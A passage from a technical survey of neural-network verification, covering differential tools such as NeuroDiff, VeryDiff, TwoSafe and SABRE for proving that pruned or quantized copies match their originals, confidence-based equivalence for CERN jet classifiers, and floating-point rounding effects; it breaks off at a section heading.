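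If one neuron is on and the other is only just unstable, the correction is small. For example, if the original's neuron is on and b ranges from −0.1 to 2, the difference falls by at most 0.1. If both neurons are unstable, the ReLUs may leave the difference unchanged, reduce it or remove it, depending on the input.

### From ReluDiff to NeuroDiff

ReluDiff, the first tool built on this idea, bounds the difference above and below with formulas in the network's inputs. At an unstable neuron, it often has to replace these formulas with fixed numbers. In the example above, it would keep the bounds −0.1 and 0.1 but lose the formula 0.1x, so in later layers it could no longer cancel the difference against other terms that depend on x.

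*NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) made two improvements. The first replaces the fixed numerical bounds with linear ones. If the difference d before two unstable ReLUs lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the difference afterwards lies between d/2 − 0.05 and d/2 + 0.05. At d = 0.1, that range is 0 to 0.1. Because the bounds vary with d, they keep part of the dependence on the input.

The second improvement represents the difference at each selected unstable neuron with a new variable, treated like an extra input. Suppose a difference s between −0.1 and 0.1 reaches the output by two routes, once with weight 1 and once with weight −1. With a variable for s, the total is s − s = 0. A tool that tracks only the range of s would add the ranges from the two routes and get −0.2 to 0.2. New variables take time to process, however, and too many can make the bounds worse, so NeuroDiff uses heuristics to decide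 where to add them.

Paulsen and Wang illustrate the effect with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. The copy has the same weights rounded to whole numbers, an extreme form of quantization. Both inputs range from −2 to 2.

| Method | Bounds on the difference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | −21.83 to 21.12 | 42.95 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 | 5.67 |
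| NeuroDiff, sloping bounds only | −1.97 to 1.42 | 3.39 |
| NeuroDiff, with new variables | −1.65 to 1.18 | 2.83 |

Tracking the difference, even as crudely as ReluDiff does, accounts for most of the improvement. Paulsen and Wang also compared NeuroDiff with ReluDiff on 49 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, image classification and human activity recognition. In the best cases, NeuroDiff was 1,000 times faster and five times more accurate than ReluDiff.

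If the bounds are too loose to prove equivalence, both tools split the input region and try again on each part. They also require the two networks to have the same structure. Pruned networks can meet this requirement, since a removed weight can be set to zero and a removed neuron can be kept with all its incoming weights set to zero.

### Exact methods

Other tools avoid approximation by representing every ReLU exactly. MILPEquiv writes both networks as one mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a ReLU has an input p between −1 and 1 and an output P, a variable s that can only be 0 or 1 is enough to describe it:

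P ≥ 0, P ≥ p, P ≤ s, P ≤ p + 1 − s.

These constraints force P to equal p when s = 1 and zero when s = 0. A general-purpose solver can then look for the input at which the two networks differ most. The result is exact, but every unstable neuron in either network adds a variable with two possible values, so 100 unstable neurons in each network give up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations.

NNEquiv, from the 2021 work on geometric path enumeration, uses star sets. A star set pairs a region defined by linear constraints with an affine map that gives the network's values at every point in the region. At an unstable neuron, the tool splits the region in two where that neuron's input is zero. The neuron's ReLU is then affine on each part, so the tool can continue without approximation error.

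Exact methods can compare two networks of quite different designs because they do not need to match neurons between them. However, they do not use the main advantage of a compressed copy, which is that its weights are almost the same as the original's.

### VeryDiff and its results

VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues built in 2024, combines difference tracking with zonotopes. It propagates three zonotopes side by side, one for each network and one for the difference, all sharing the same input variables. Whenever a pair of ReLUs requires a new approximation of the difference, VeryDiff adds another variable, so it tracks errors that NeuroDiff tracks only at selected neurons.

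If the final bounds exceed ε, VeryDiff halves the range of one input and repeats the analysis on both halves. To choose the input, it estimates how much each one affects the output bounds, both directly and through unstable neurons. In the two-layer example, a single split at x = 0 gives an exact answer. Both neurons are off in one half, where the difference is 0, and on in the other, where the difference is 0.29x. Because VeryDiff splits only inputs, not neurons, it does not guarantee an answer for every problem, even with unlimited time.

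Teuber and colleagues compared it with four other tools on two existing benchmarks. The first had 306 problems and used ACAS networks with 5% to 30% of their neurons pruned. The tools had to show that no score changed by 0.05 or more in regions taken from the original safety rules. The second had 701 problems and used a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, 5% of which had been pruned, and a tolerance of 1. These problems allowed either a change of 3 to 6 grey levels in every pixel or any change in 15 to 24 chosen pixels.

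| Tool | Method | ACAS: proved | ACAS: counterexample | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | zonotopes for the difference | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | general verifier | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | general verifier | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | star sets | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | mixed-integer program | 16 | 3 | – | – |

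VeryDiff settled all but three of the ACAS problems and proved twice as many digit problems as α,β-CROWN. MILPEquiv timed out so often on the digit problems that the researchers stopped after 400, of which it had proved seven.

Tracking differences between the two networks explains little of VeryDiff's lead on ACAS. When Teuber and colleagues switched this feature off, VeryDiff still proved 149 of the problems, and the typical problem took slightly less time. ACAS networks have only five inputs, so repeatedly splitting the input space probably makes the pieces small enough that analyzing each network separately succeeds.

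On the digits, VeryDiff needed difference tracking for most of its proofs. It proved 352 problems with tracking and 23 without, and none of those 23 involved the larger changes to the images. Splitting helps little when there are 784 pixels, so the first set of bounds has to be nearly tight enough already.

In the comparison with α,β-CROWN, every tool ran on a single thread of an ordinary desktop processor, with a limit of two minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors, so the experiment does not measure its performance on suitable hardware. For the digits, α,β-CROWN also spent 80% of its time refining bounds, and Teuber and colleagues warn that the measured speed advantage over it, a median factor of 517, may be exaggerated. They consider the difference in the number of proofs reliable.

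α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digits, probably because it starts with a dedicated attack. An engineer can therefore gain from running both tools. Together they would settle at least 462 of the 701 digit problems, compared with 414 for VeryDiff and 285 for α,β-CROWN alone.

NeuroDiff is not in the table because its program checks a weaker property, which bounds the change in only one score, usually that of the predicted class. On this property, VeryDiff proved 169 of 338 ACAS problems and NeuroDiff proved 121. On the digit problems, which here included two larger networks, VeryDiff proved 457 of 1,089 and NeuroDiff proved 410. This smaller gap suggests that for images, tracking the difference at all matters more than using zonotopes to track it.

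Half of the ACAS problems had counterexamples, even after the researchers removed those in which the two networks disagreed at the centre of the region. So when a tool fails to prove equivalence, it is often because the copy behaves differently. A tolerance of 0.05 may be stricter than necessary, but it guarantees the same advice only where the best option leads by more than 0.1. On the digits, a tolerance of 1 guarantees the same answer only where the lead is more than 2.

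### When tracking the difference stops helping

Difference tracking works because W₁ − W₂ is small. More pruning makes this difference larger, as does any training after pruning, because training also changes the remaining weights. Teuber and colleagues measured this effect on small networks that classify grains of rice, for an equivalence property based on confidence. When the absolute weight changes added up to less than 20, difference tracking made the typical proof more than 100 times faster than analyzing the two networks separately. The benefit declined as the sum grew and was greatest for sums below 100.

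Difference tracking can still help after a pruned network is retrained. The researchers pruned 21% or 51% of the weights in several digit classifiers and trained them further. On the resulting copies, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 484 of 3,200 problems with difference tracking and in 106 without it. Counterexamples settled another 310, but about three quarters of the problems remained unsettled.

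Depth also limits the advantage, which was smaller in networks with four hidden layers than in those with two. One reason is that deeper networks contain more changed weights. Teuber and colleagues also suspect that approximation errors build up from layer to layer, as they do when a tool analyses a single network. They suggest that engineers who plan to prove equivalence make their networks wider rather than deeper.

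The two networks must also have the same number of layers, and neurons in the same position should do roughly the same job. A tool can add dummy neurons to a narrower layer, but it cannot detect that two neurons have swapped places. Suppose the original computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the copy computes the same terms in the opposite order. Their outputs are identical, but with x between −1 and 1, a tool that pairs neurons by position bounds the difference between −2 and 2. This is no better than computing each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other. A small network trained from scratch to imitate a large one has the same problem throughout, because nothing makes its neurons correspond to those of the large network.

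### Quantized networks

Rounding usually changes each weight only slightly, so quantization seems ideal for difference tracking. If weights lie between −1 and 1 and one byte represents 255 evenly spaced levels, each weight changes by at most 0.0039. For a neuron with 100 inputs between 0 and 1, this could shift the sum by up to 0.39. A verifier can compute a tighter bound from the actual rounding errors. If these are spread evenly, the positive errors add up to about 0.1 and the negative ones to about −0.1, so rounding these weights shifts the sum by at most about 0.1 in either direction.

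Many quantized networks also round the numbers they compute in each layer, so that the device can work entirely with integers. If the rounding step is h, rounding can shift the difference between the original network and its quantized copy by up to h/2 in either direction at every neuron, and later layers multiply this error by their weights. Rounding also makes the copy's output a step function. A verifier that models the copy as affine maps and ReLUs analyses a continuous function instead, so its proof may not hold for the network on the device.

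QEBVerif is a tool designed for quantized networks. Teuber and colleagues describe its analysis as sound and complete for such networks, but they could not apply it directly to the pruned networks in their tests.

They also left out the quantized networks on which Paulsen and colleagues had tested the earlier differential tools. Their reason was that no available equivalence verifier, including VeryDiff, has a rigorous argument that its results still hold when computers round numbers. The published VeryDiff results are therefore evidence about pruning, and only indirectly about quantization.

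### Certificates after pruning, and probabilistic certificates

Sometimes an engineer only needs to know whether an existing robustness certificate still holds for the compressed network. When pruning removes one neuron from the last hidden layer, a short calculation is enough to check this. Suppose the neuron's value lies between 0 and 0.5 in the certified region, and its weight is 0.3 for the winning class and −0.1 for the closest rival. Removing it lowers the winning score by at most 0.15 and raises the rival's by at most 0.05, so the margin shrinks by at most 0.2. If the original network had a certified margin of 0.25 over this rival, the pruned network still has a margin of at least 0.05.

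The general condition with ε would have failed here, because twice the largest change in a single score is 0.3, which exceeds the margin. If the pruned neurons are in earlier layers, the verifier must first propagate the change through the remaining layers using the rules for differences. Le and Cao (January 2026) also study robustness certificates after pruning.

*SimCert* (March 2026) offers probabilistic certificates for compressed networks instead of proofs. The simplest certificate of this kind comes from random sampling. If an engineer runs the original and compressed networks on a million random inputs and their outputs never differ by more than the tolerance, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the outputs differ by more than the tolerance on fewer than three inputs in a million.

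Comparing two networks by sampling is easier than testing one network for errors, because nobody has to know the correct answer. It also works for networks of any size or structure, and the engineer can run the quantized copy on the actual device, so the comparison includes the device's rounding. But like other random tests, it gives no protection against an attacker.

### Writing a specification for two networks

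Before version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, users had to merge the two networks into one file to state an equivalence problem, as Teuber and colleagues did for α,β-CROWN and Marabou. The old version also had no formal grammar, and different tools accepted slightly different variants of it.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, December 2025) announced the new version, which has a formal grammar. A specification of ε-equivalence can now name the original network and its copy separately and describe a counterexample, in which the two networks' inputs are equal and lie in the region, and at least one pair of scores differs by ε or more. A specification can also use the same network twice, as global robustness requires.

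Developers of verification tools adopted the new version quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 were available in both versions, and that four in the extended track were available only in version 2.0. Tools could handle most of the new files and used the old ones for the rest. The organisers hope to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

Two of the four new benchmarks, isomorphic_acasxu and monotonic_acasxu, are based on the collision avoidance networks. The organisers had not received a description of either when they published their report. Judging by its name, isomorphic_acasxu seems to compare networks with the same structure but different weights. It has 50 instances, with an average time limit of 100 seconds.

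| Tool | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 12 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 18 |

PyRAT's developers credit its ability to handle such problems to zonotopes that represent relations between inputs and between networks. This may be why it proved more instances than Vibecheck, which did much better in the competition as a whole. However, α,β-CROWN settled every instance, and its developers mention no special treatment of differences. If the benchmark does test equivalence, a strong general verifier running on a graphics processor can now check it without tracking differences, at least for small networks with five inputs. VeryDiff's own results on ACAS also support this. Neither VeryDiff nor NeuroDiff took part, so the competition does not compare them directly with these verifiers.

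In the second benchmark, four tools found counterexamples for all 50 instances, and CORA found them for 47. A monotonicity property typically requires that a larger input never leads to a smaller output, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs where the larger one gives the smaller output. Because none of the 50 properties holds, the benchmark tests only how well tools search for counterexamples and doesn't measure how hard monotonicity is to prove.

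## Particle classification at CERN: guarantees over large regions

The equivalence proofs for digit classifiers covered small changes to chosen images. Such proofs would be of little use for a network that sorts the products of particle collisions, because almost every collision is new to it. Teuber and colleagues looked for a form of equivalence that a tool can prove over a large region of inputs. They tested it on networks designed for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN. Their property requires two networks to assign the same label only where the reference network is confident. In 2026 an overlapping group used the same restriction to prove global robustness for much larger networks than before.

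### Sorting jets under time limits

The LHC experiments produce data faster than ordinary computers can process it. A first filter, the Level 1 trigger, therefore has to select events within strict time limits. It runs on custom hardware such as FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. Ordinary processors then analyse the remaining events.

A jet is a narrow spray of particles that gives a clue to what happened in a collision. A jet classifier takes 16 measured features of a jet and assigns it to one of five classes according to the kind of particle that produced it. Only a very small network can keep up with the collisions, so an engineer might train a network, prune it, and train it further to recover the lost accuracy. Athavale and colleagues describe such networks as already in use at CERN, while Teuber and colleagues say only that they could eventually run in the Level 1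 trigger.

The engineer wants to know whether the pruned copy will classify future jets as the original would. A proof about the neighbourhood of one recorded jet helps only if a future jet falls into that neighbourhood, which is unlikely with 16 features. A box spanning a tenth of each feature's range fills only 10⁻¹⁶ of the input space, so even a million such boxes would cover at most one part in ten billion. Real jets are not spread evenly over the space, but the engineer can already learn about typical jets from a test set, so a proof is most valuable for the inputs that the test set misses.

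Teuber and colleagues trained four jet classifiers with 40 to 160 ReLUs, each of which labelled about 75% of the test jets correctly. To make 40 copies to compare with the originals, they removed between 10% and 50% of the neurons and trained the pruned networks further, for one pass through the training data or a tenth of a pass. The input regions were boxes around the average jet that extended 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations in every feature. If each feature followed a normal distribution, the largest box would contain at least 95% of all jets.

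### Why difference bounds fail for labels

Top-1 equivalence, which requires the same label everywhere in the region, seems the natural property for a classifier. Tracking the difference between the two networks hardly helps to prove it, however, and a short calculation shows why. At some input, let the reference prefer class k to class j by a margin m. If pruning reduces this margin by an amount c, then

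copy's margin = m − c.

The copy must assign class k wherever the reference does, including at inputs where m is zero or close to it. At those inputs, the copy keeps the label only if c is not positive. A proof from difference bounds therefore has to show that the copy never loses any margin, even though pruning usually raises some scores and lowers others.

Such a proof can fail even when the labels always agree. For example, the small reference network with scores x and 1 − x always chooses the same class as a copy that halves both scores. For x between 0.5 and 1, the reference's margin lies between 0 and 1, and the copy reduces that margin by between 0 and 0.5. A tool that uses only these two ranges cannot rule out a margin of 0 combined with a reduction of 0.5, which would change the label.

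Tighter bounds on the difference reduce the possible loss but rarely remove it. Teuber and colleagues conclude that the problem affects all differential verification, whether the tool uses zonotopes or some other shape. Top-1 equivalence requires the copy's margin to be at least zero whenever the reference's is, so there is no spare margin to absorb a difference between the networks.

Their experiments are consistent with this explanation. They ran their tool VeryDiff with and without difference tracking on two sets of digit problems. On 2,400 problems with retrained copies, it proved top-1 equivalence 1,401 times with tracking and 1,433 times without. On 1,199 problems with copies that had only been pruned, it did so 885 times with tracking and 895 times without. Tracking also reduced the number of counterexamples found, from 152 to 131 on the first set and from 74 to 53 on the second. A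 typical problem took about a quarter longer with tracking, so the tool had less time to split the input region. For ε-equivalence on retrained copies, however, tracking more than quadrupled the number of proofs.

### Requiring a confident reference

To create some spare margin, Teuber and colleagues leave out the inputs on which the reference is unsure. A copy g is δ-top-1 equivalent to a reference f on a region D if the two agree wherever the reference's confidence is at least δ:

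for all x in D: if confidence f(x) ≥ δ, then label f(x) = label g(x).

The copy's own confidence does not matter. The threshold δ is at least one half, so at most one class can exceed it.

Confidence comes from the softmax function, so a minimum confidence implies a minimum margin. Let yᵢ be the winning score, and suppose that its confidence is at least δ:

e^(yᵢ) ≥ δ · (sum of e^(yⱼ) over all classes j).

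Moving the winning class's own term to the left gives

(1 − δ) · e^(yᵢ) ≥ δ · (sum of e^(yⱼ) over all other classes j).

Every term in the sum is positive, so the inequality still holds if we keep only one rival j. Dividing by (1 − δ) · e^(yⱼ) and taking logarithms, we get

yᵢ − yⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

If no score changes by more than ε, this spare margin shrinks by at most 2ε in the copy, so the label stays the same whenever 2ε is below ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

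| Minimum confidence δ | Guaranteed margin | Each score may change by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 0.9999999 | 16.12 | 8.06 |

The earlier two-network example shows how little confidence may be needed. The reference has scores x and 1 − x, the copy has scores 0.9x and 1 − x, and the two networks disagree when x is between 0.5 and about 0.526. With δ = 0.52, the property covers only inputs where the reference's margin is at least 0.08, which means x is at most 0.46 or at least 0.54. The property covers none of the inputs where the networks disagree, so the copy is δ-top-1 equivalent.

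The largest difference between the scores, 0.1 over the whole interval, is not enough to prove this. With that bound alone, the margin would have to exceed 0.2, which would prove equivalence only for δ of about 0.55 or more. A tool that keeps the formula 0.1x for the difference can prove it. At x = 0.54, the difference of 0.054 reduces the copy's margin from 0.08 to 0.026, so the copy still chooses class 1, and its margin grows as x increases.

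VeryDiff keeps such formulas where it can and passes them to a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. For each pair of classes k and j, solving the program gives the largest lead class j could have over class k in the copy when the reference classifies the input as k with the guaranteed margin. With five classes there are 20 such pairs. If none of the leads can be positive, VeryDiff has proved the property for that piece of the region. Otherwise it checks the suspected counterexample on the real networks and, if necessary, splits the region.

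Replacing confidence with a margin is exact for two classes but not for five. If the winning score leads each of four rivals by exactly 2.20, its confidence is 9/(9 + 4), or about 69%. At δ = 0.9 the tool therefore also examines some inputs with confidences between 69% and 90%, which the property does not cover. These extra inputs cannot make a proof wrong, but they can make the tool stop at a false counterexample. This happened in 62 queries in the CERN experiments, and further search found a real counterexample in 52 of them.

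### Results on the jet classifiers

Teuber and colleagues combined the 40 copies with the five box sizes and eight thresholds (0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and so on up to 0.9999999), which gave 1,600 queries. Within ten minutes per query, VeryDiff refuted 1,427, proved 77 and left 96 undecided.

Pruning had badly damaged many of the copies, which explains some of the refutations. In 17 of the 40, accuracy had fallen from about 75% to below 57%, in some cases to about a third. These copies should not count as equivalent to the originals under any sensible property. Even if VeryDiff refuted all 680 queries about them, it must also have refuted at least 747 of the 920 queries about the other 23 copies, whose accuracy was nearly unchanged. A copy can therefore match the original's accuracy and still classify some inputs differently where the original is confident.

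Some of these counterexamples may not matter to a physicist. A box is easy to write down, but it includes every combination of feature values within its bounds, whether or not a collision can produce it. The largest box contains inputs in which all 16 features are three standard deviations above average at once, and perhaps no jet looks like that.

On the same queries, the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved only 18. On queries both tools proved, VeryDiff was typically about 324 times faster. As in the earlier comparison, both ran on a single processor thread, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. The researchers also had to add an extra layer to the networks because α,β-CROWN did not directly support the output conditions they needed.

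Difference tracking explains little of the gap in the number of proofs. Without it, VeryDiff still proved 73 of the queries, including three that it missed with tracking. Tracking mainly made the proofs faster, by a factor of up to 677 at δ = 0.99. In one case, VeryDiff with tracking took 300 seconds to prove that a network with two layers of 20 neurons was equivalent, at δ = 0.9, to a version with 10% of the neurons removed. Without tracking, it made four times as many splits in ten minutes and covered only 19% of the region.

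Whether tracking helps depends on the threshold δ. At δ = 0.5, the guaranteed margin is zero and the problem is the same as top-1 equivalence. Close to δ = 1, so few inputs remain that separate bounds on the two networks are often enough. The seven queries that VeryDiff proved only with tracking had thresholds from 0.9 to 0.9999, and the three that it proved only without tracking had the highest threshold, 0.9999999. Teuber and colleagues suspect that tracking helps most somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

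A proof at the highest threshold guarantees almost nothing. It covers only inputs to which the reference gives a confidence of at least 99.99999%, which requires a margin of about 16 over every other class. If a region contains no such input, every copy passes, including one that always gives the wrong answer. For example, the small reference network's largest margin is 1, so its confidence never exceeds 73%, and any copy is δ-top-1 equivalent to it even for δ = 0.75.

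The number of proofs therefore has to be read together with their thresholds. α,β-CROWN obtained a guarantee for only ten of the copies. For seven of those ten, VeryDiff proved equivalence at a lower threshold, which is a stronger result. For the other three, both tools succeeded only at 0.9999999. Teuber and colleagues do not report how the 77 proofs divide among the box sizes, so many of the proofs may be for small boxes.

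VeryDiff had a higher success rate on networks that classify grains of rice. These networks have seven inputs and two classes, so the margin condition is exact. For copies that were only pruned, VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 queries with tracking and 200 without. For retrained copies, it proved 347 of 1,152 with tracking and 339 without.

### One network and two inputs

Global robustness fails at every decision boundary, but it can hold if inputs with low confidence are exempt. Athavale, Bartocci and others proposed this exemption in 2024, and the 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues distinguishes two ways of making it.

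The asymmetric version requires that if the network's confidence at x is above δ, every input within r of x gets the same label. The symmetric version applies only if the network's confidence is high at both inputs, so a high-confidence "dog" may be within r of a low-confidence "cat", but not of a high-confidence one. Athavale and colleagues argue that the symmetric version is often sufficient, because an operator can reject low-confidence predictions or send them to a person.

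For the small reference network with r = 0.1 and δ = 0.53, only the symmetric version holds. A confidence above 0.53 requires a margin above 0.12, so the network is confident in class 2 below 0.44 and in class 1 above 0.56. These two regions are 0.12 apart, so two inputs within 0.1 of each other cannot be in different regions. The asymmetric version fails because the network confidently assigns 0.57 to class 1 but assigns 0.49, which is 0.08 away, to class 2 with confidence below 0.53.

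TwoSafe, a tool that Athavale and colleagues presented in June 2026, proves both versions. It uses VeryDiff's method of tracking differences, but compares two inputs on one network instead of two networks on one input. Because both runs use the same weights, each layer transforms the difference between the inputs without adding a new one.

The difficulty is to describe the pairs of inputs correctly. Let an input range from 0 to 1, with r = 0.1. If the tool wrote both inputs as 0.5 + 0.5e₁, it would consider only identical pairs and could "prove" false properties. With an independent variable for each input, the difference could be as large as 1. If the second input were the first plus 0.1e₂, it could range from −0.1 to 1.1, and the tool might report counterexamples outside the permitted region. TwoSafe instead writes

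x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂
x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃.

The shared variable e₁ moves both inputs together, and each of the other two variables moves one input by up to 0.05. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, the two differ by at most 0.1, and every pair within these limits is included. Athavale and colleagues call the result a differential halo zonotope because each point reached by the shared variables has a small halo of possible inputs around it.

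Splitting must also preserve every pair of neighbours, so TwoSafe halves the range of e₁. One piece then contains inputs from 0 to 0.55 and the other contains inputs from 0.45 to 1. Without this overlap, a cut at 0.5 would stop the tool from comparing 0.49 with 0.51.

With this method, researchers can prove confidence-based global robustness for much larger networks. Athavale and colleagues say the 2024 work had reached 15 ReLUs, although Teuber and colleagues put its limit at 50. TwoSafe handled a jet classifier with 80 ReLUs, an ACAS Xu network with 300, and a network with 500 that recognises activities such as walking and standing from 561 sensor measurements. Networks of this last kind run on wearable devices, which have little memory and power. The table shows the results for the CERN and wearable-sensor networks, with a limit of two hours per query.

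| Network and radius r | Confidence δ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 0.001 | 0.6 and 0.7 | no answer | no answer |
| CERN, 0.001 | 0.8 | no answer | proved in 58 s |
| CERN, 0.001 | 0.9 | proved in 0.7 s | proved in 38 s |
| CERN, 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 2.4 s | proved in 5.4 s |
| Sensors, 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 | proved in 1.4 to 2.4 s | proved in 6 to 12 s |
| Sensors, 0.01 | 0.6 | no answer | counterexample in 11 s |
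| Sensors, 0.01 | 0.7 and 0.8 | no answer | no answer |
| Sensors, 0.01 | 0.9 | no answer | proved in 11 s |
| Sensors, 0.01 | 0.99 | proved in 2.5 s | proved in 7.2 s |

The asymmetric version implies the symmetric one, so the symmetric proofs add information only where the asymmetric query has no answer. This happens twice in the table, for the jet classifier at 0.8 and for the sensor network at 0.9 with the larger radius. The implication also settles a query on which TwoSafe ran out of memory, because the counterexample to the symmetric property at 0.6 also violates the asymmetric one.

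In a comparison by Athavale and colleagues, the older tool handled only a tiny network that predicts bar exam results. It ran out of memory on the sensor network. On the jet classifier it mostly reported false counterexamples, because its approximation of confidence can be off by up to 0.4 with five classes. At δ = 0.9, it may therefore report a counterexample with a confidence of only 0.5.

For the ACAS Xu network, it took TwoSafe almost two hours to prove the symmetric property at δ = 0.6 and about two and a half minutes at 0.99. Higher thresholds leave fewer pairs to check. This network has only five inputs but six hidden layers, so approximation errors build up over more layers.

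These proofs cover far more inputs than a proof around a single data point, but the changes they allow are very small. The sensor measurements range from −1 to 1, so a radius of 0.001 is 0.05% of the range, and real sensor noise may well exceed it. For the jet classifier, the region includes only values from −0.5 to 0.5 for each normalised feature. If the unit is a standard deviation, as in the equivalence experiments, a normally distributed feature falls in this range about 38% of the time, so the region would leave out most jets.

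### Splitting on the difference between neurons

SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues presented in August 2026, proves a form of global robustness that does not use confidence. This property holds if one chosen score changes by at most a tolerance t whenever the input changes by at most r.

TwoSafe refines its bounds by splitting the inputs, while SABRE splits on the difference d between the values that one neuron inside the network receives in the two runs. If d lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and the neuron's ReLU is unstable in both runs, the usual bounds put the difference after the ReLU between d/2 − 0.05 and d/2 + 0.05. At d = 0 they allow a difference of up to 0.05, although equal inputs to a ReLU always give equal outputs. SABRE removes this error by considering positive and negative d separately, since the difference after the ReLU then lies between 0 and d in each case.

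Ordinary branch and bound splits on whether a neuron is on or off in one of the runs. In Fukuda and colleagues' small example network, one such split bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while one split on the sign of a neuron's difference between the runs gives −0.067 to 0.15. SABRE chooses the neuron by estimating, from quantities it has already computed, how much each possible split would tighten the final bounds.

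SABRE's disadvantage is that it is incomplete. Even when d is known to be 0.1, the difference after the ReLUs can be anything from 0 to 0.1, depending on whether the neurons are on. Further splits on the signs of differences cannot remove this uncertainty. Splitting on the individual neurons would, but it produces more cases.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. They first ran RaVeN, an existing tool that tracks differences without splitting, and then tried to solve the remaining problems by splitting. For comparison, they built two versions that split on individual neurons. The table shows the better of the two for each benchmark.

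| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

SABRE solved 204 problems that RaVeN had not, raising the total from 115 to 319, or 39% of the problems. Splitting on randomly chosen neuron differences added only 116 solutions, so the choice of neuron matters a great deal.

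CIFAR-10 is the exception, largely because of the radius. When inputs could differ by only one grey level, SABRE added 5 solutions and each of the other versions added 16. At three grey levels, SABRE added 8 and the others added 4 each. Small input differences produce small differences inside the network, so knowing their signs helps less. The CIFAR-10 network also has many more unstable neurons than the other image networks, and each split on a difference removes only a small part of the total error.

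SABRE's networks have between 305 and 9,518 neurons and appear much larger than TwoSafe's. SABRE's property is global in form because it compares pairs of inputs, but for images both inputs must lie in a small box around one picture, within 2 to 12 grey levels of the original. TwoSafe's regions for the sensor network, by contrast, span the whole normalised range. The two tools also prove different properties, so these results do not show which is stronger.

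### How much to rely on confidence

δ-top-1 equivalence and TwoSafe's properties depend on confidence, but SABRE's property does not. This dependence is a weakness because a network's confidence can change while its labels stay the same. If we divide both scores of the small reference network by ten, it still chooses the same class for every input, but its confidence never exceeds 52.5%. At δ = 0.53, no input meets the confidence condition, so every copy is vacuously equivalent to the network, and the network is vacuously globally robust for any radius.

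Multiplying the scores by ten has the opposite effect. At δ = 0.52 the property covers every input above 0.504, including most of the strip where the copy assigns the other class. The equivalence that held for the original reference therefore fails, although neither network's labels have changed. Global robustness also becomes harder to satisfy, because inputs closer to the decision boundary now get confident predictions.

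An overconfident network also weakens a guarantee that does hold. The property excludes inputs on which the network has low confidence, but an overconfident network gives many wrong answers with high confidence. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits received wrong labels with very high confidence. A copy that is equivalent at δ = 0.9 would have to repeat such mistakes.

One remedy is calibration. In a calibrated network, about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct, so the threshold has a definite meaning. Developers can often improve calibration by dividing all scores by one number chosen on test data. This doesn't change the predicted labels, but it affects which inputs the guarantee covers, so it should happen before verification. Counting the test inputs above the threshold then shows whether the guarantee covers almost no inputs.

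Calibration describes an average over inputs like those in the test set, but a large box consists mostly of other inputs. A network can be well calibrated on real jets and still give extreme confidence to combinations of features that no jet has. The proof covers those inputs too, but calibration does not show that the network's confidence on them is reasonable.

For equivalence, Teuber and colleagues also argue that engineers already trust the reference network, including its confidence. If an operator relied on the original's predictions with confidence above 90%, a proof at δ = 0.9 shows that the copy gives the same labels in those cases. The argument is sound if somebody examined the original's confidence as well as its accuracy. A copy that gives the same labels also repeats the original's errors, and the jet classifiers mislabel about a quarter of all jets.

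The argument does not apply to global robustness, which has no separate reference. The network being verified determines which inputs count, so a developer could make it pass by lowering its confidence. Other evidence is needed to show that the guarantee is not empty. For the sensor network, the counterexample at r = 0.01 provides some evidence because it consists of two inputs with different labels and confidences above 0.6. The proof at r = 0.001 uses the same threshold, so it covers confident predictions of at least two classes.

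The system also needs a rule for inputs that the guarantee doesn't cover. A wearable device can wait for the next measurement, and a medical system can refer the case to a person, but the Level 1 trigger has no time for either. It could keep every event that the classifier labels with low confidence, but if there were many such events, it would pass on more data than the computers behind it could handle.

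## Verified networks that fail in execution

Almost all the proofs described so far concern networks that compute with real numbers. The devices that run these networks round the result of nearly every operation, and the order of the operations depends on the hardware and software. The network in the proof and the network in use can therefore give different labels to the same input, even with identical weights.

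Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so a computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. The result of a sum then depends on its order:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The order of additions doesn't affect a sum of real numbers, but it can change a floating-point sum because of rounding. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits the sum into parts that it computes in parallel. Software libraries also offer several algorithms for the same layer. A network's file specifies the weights but usually not the order of additions.

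In an ordinary network the numbers are similar in size, so rounding changes a score only slightly and can change the label only when the top two scores nearly tie. Such near-ties are rare among test images, but anyone who looks for them can find them.

### Near ties in ordinary networks

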